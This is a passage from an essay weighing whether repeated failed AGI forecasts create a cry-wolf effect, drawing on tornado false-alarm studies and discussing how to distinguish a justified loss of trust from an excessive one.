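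### The case that they do not

A pessimist can argue that AGI forecasts combine nearly everything that should make a cry-wolf effect worse. The public sees failed forecasts and no successful ones, critics publicise the failures, some of the forecasters stand to profit, the event has never happened, and the most ambitious responses are very expensive. False alarms may weaken even tornado warnings, which have few of these problems. Simmons and Sutter found more deaths where the false-alarm ratio was higher, and Trainor and colleagues found less sheltering. If false alarms can weaken official warnings about a familiar danger, they could damage belief in AGI much more.

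This argument counts the direction of each difference but not its size, which is unknown, so visible progress in AI might outweigh all the other differences. The tornado studies also can't establish that false alarms caused the extra deaths. And AGI forecasts have been failing since the 1980s, when Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast expired, yet Jacob Coxon's warning had an impact in September 2026. That is only weak evidence that warnings keep their effect after earlier forecasts fail, since most of the people who read his posts had probably never heard of Simon.

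A larger fall in trust would also not necessarily be a mistake. When a forecaster says 90% and the date passes without AGI, readers should trust her far less, and a survey that recorded only the drop would make this sensible reaction look like the cry-wolf effect. The harm comes when people also abandon precautions that would be worth taking even at the 10% they would have believed without her. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare the fall in trust with the fall that the record justified. The British experiment allows a rough version of this comparison. Participants reacted too little to the record of false alarms, though they could also see a stated probability each time.
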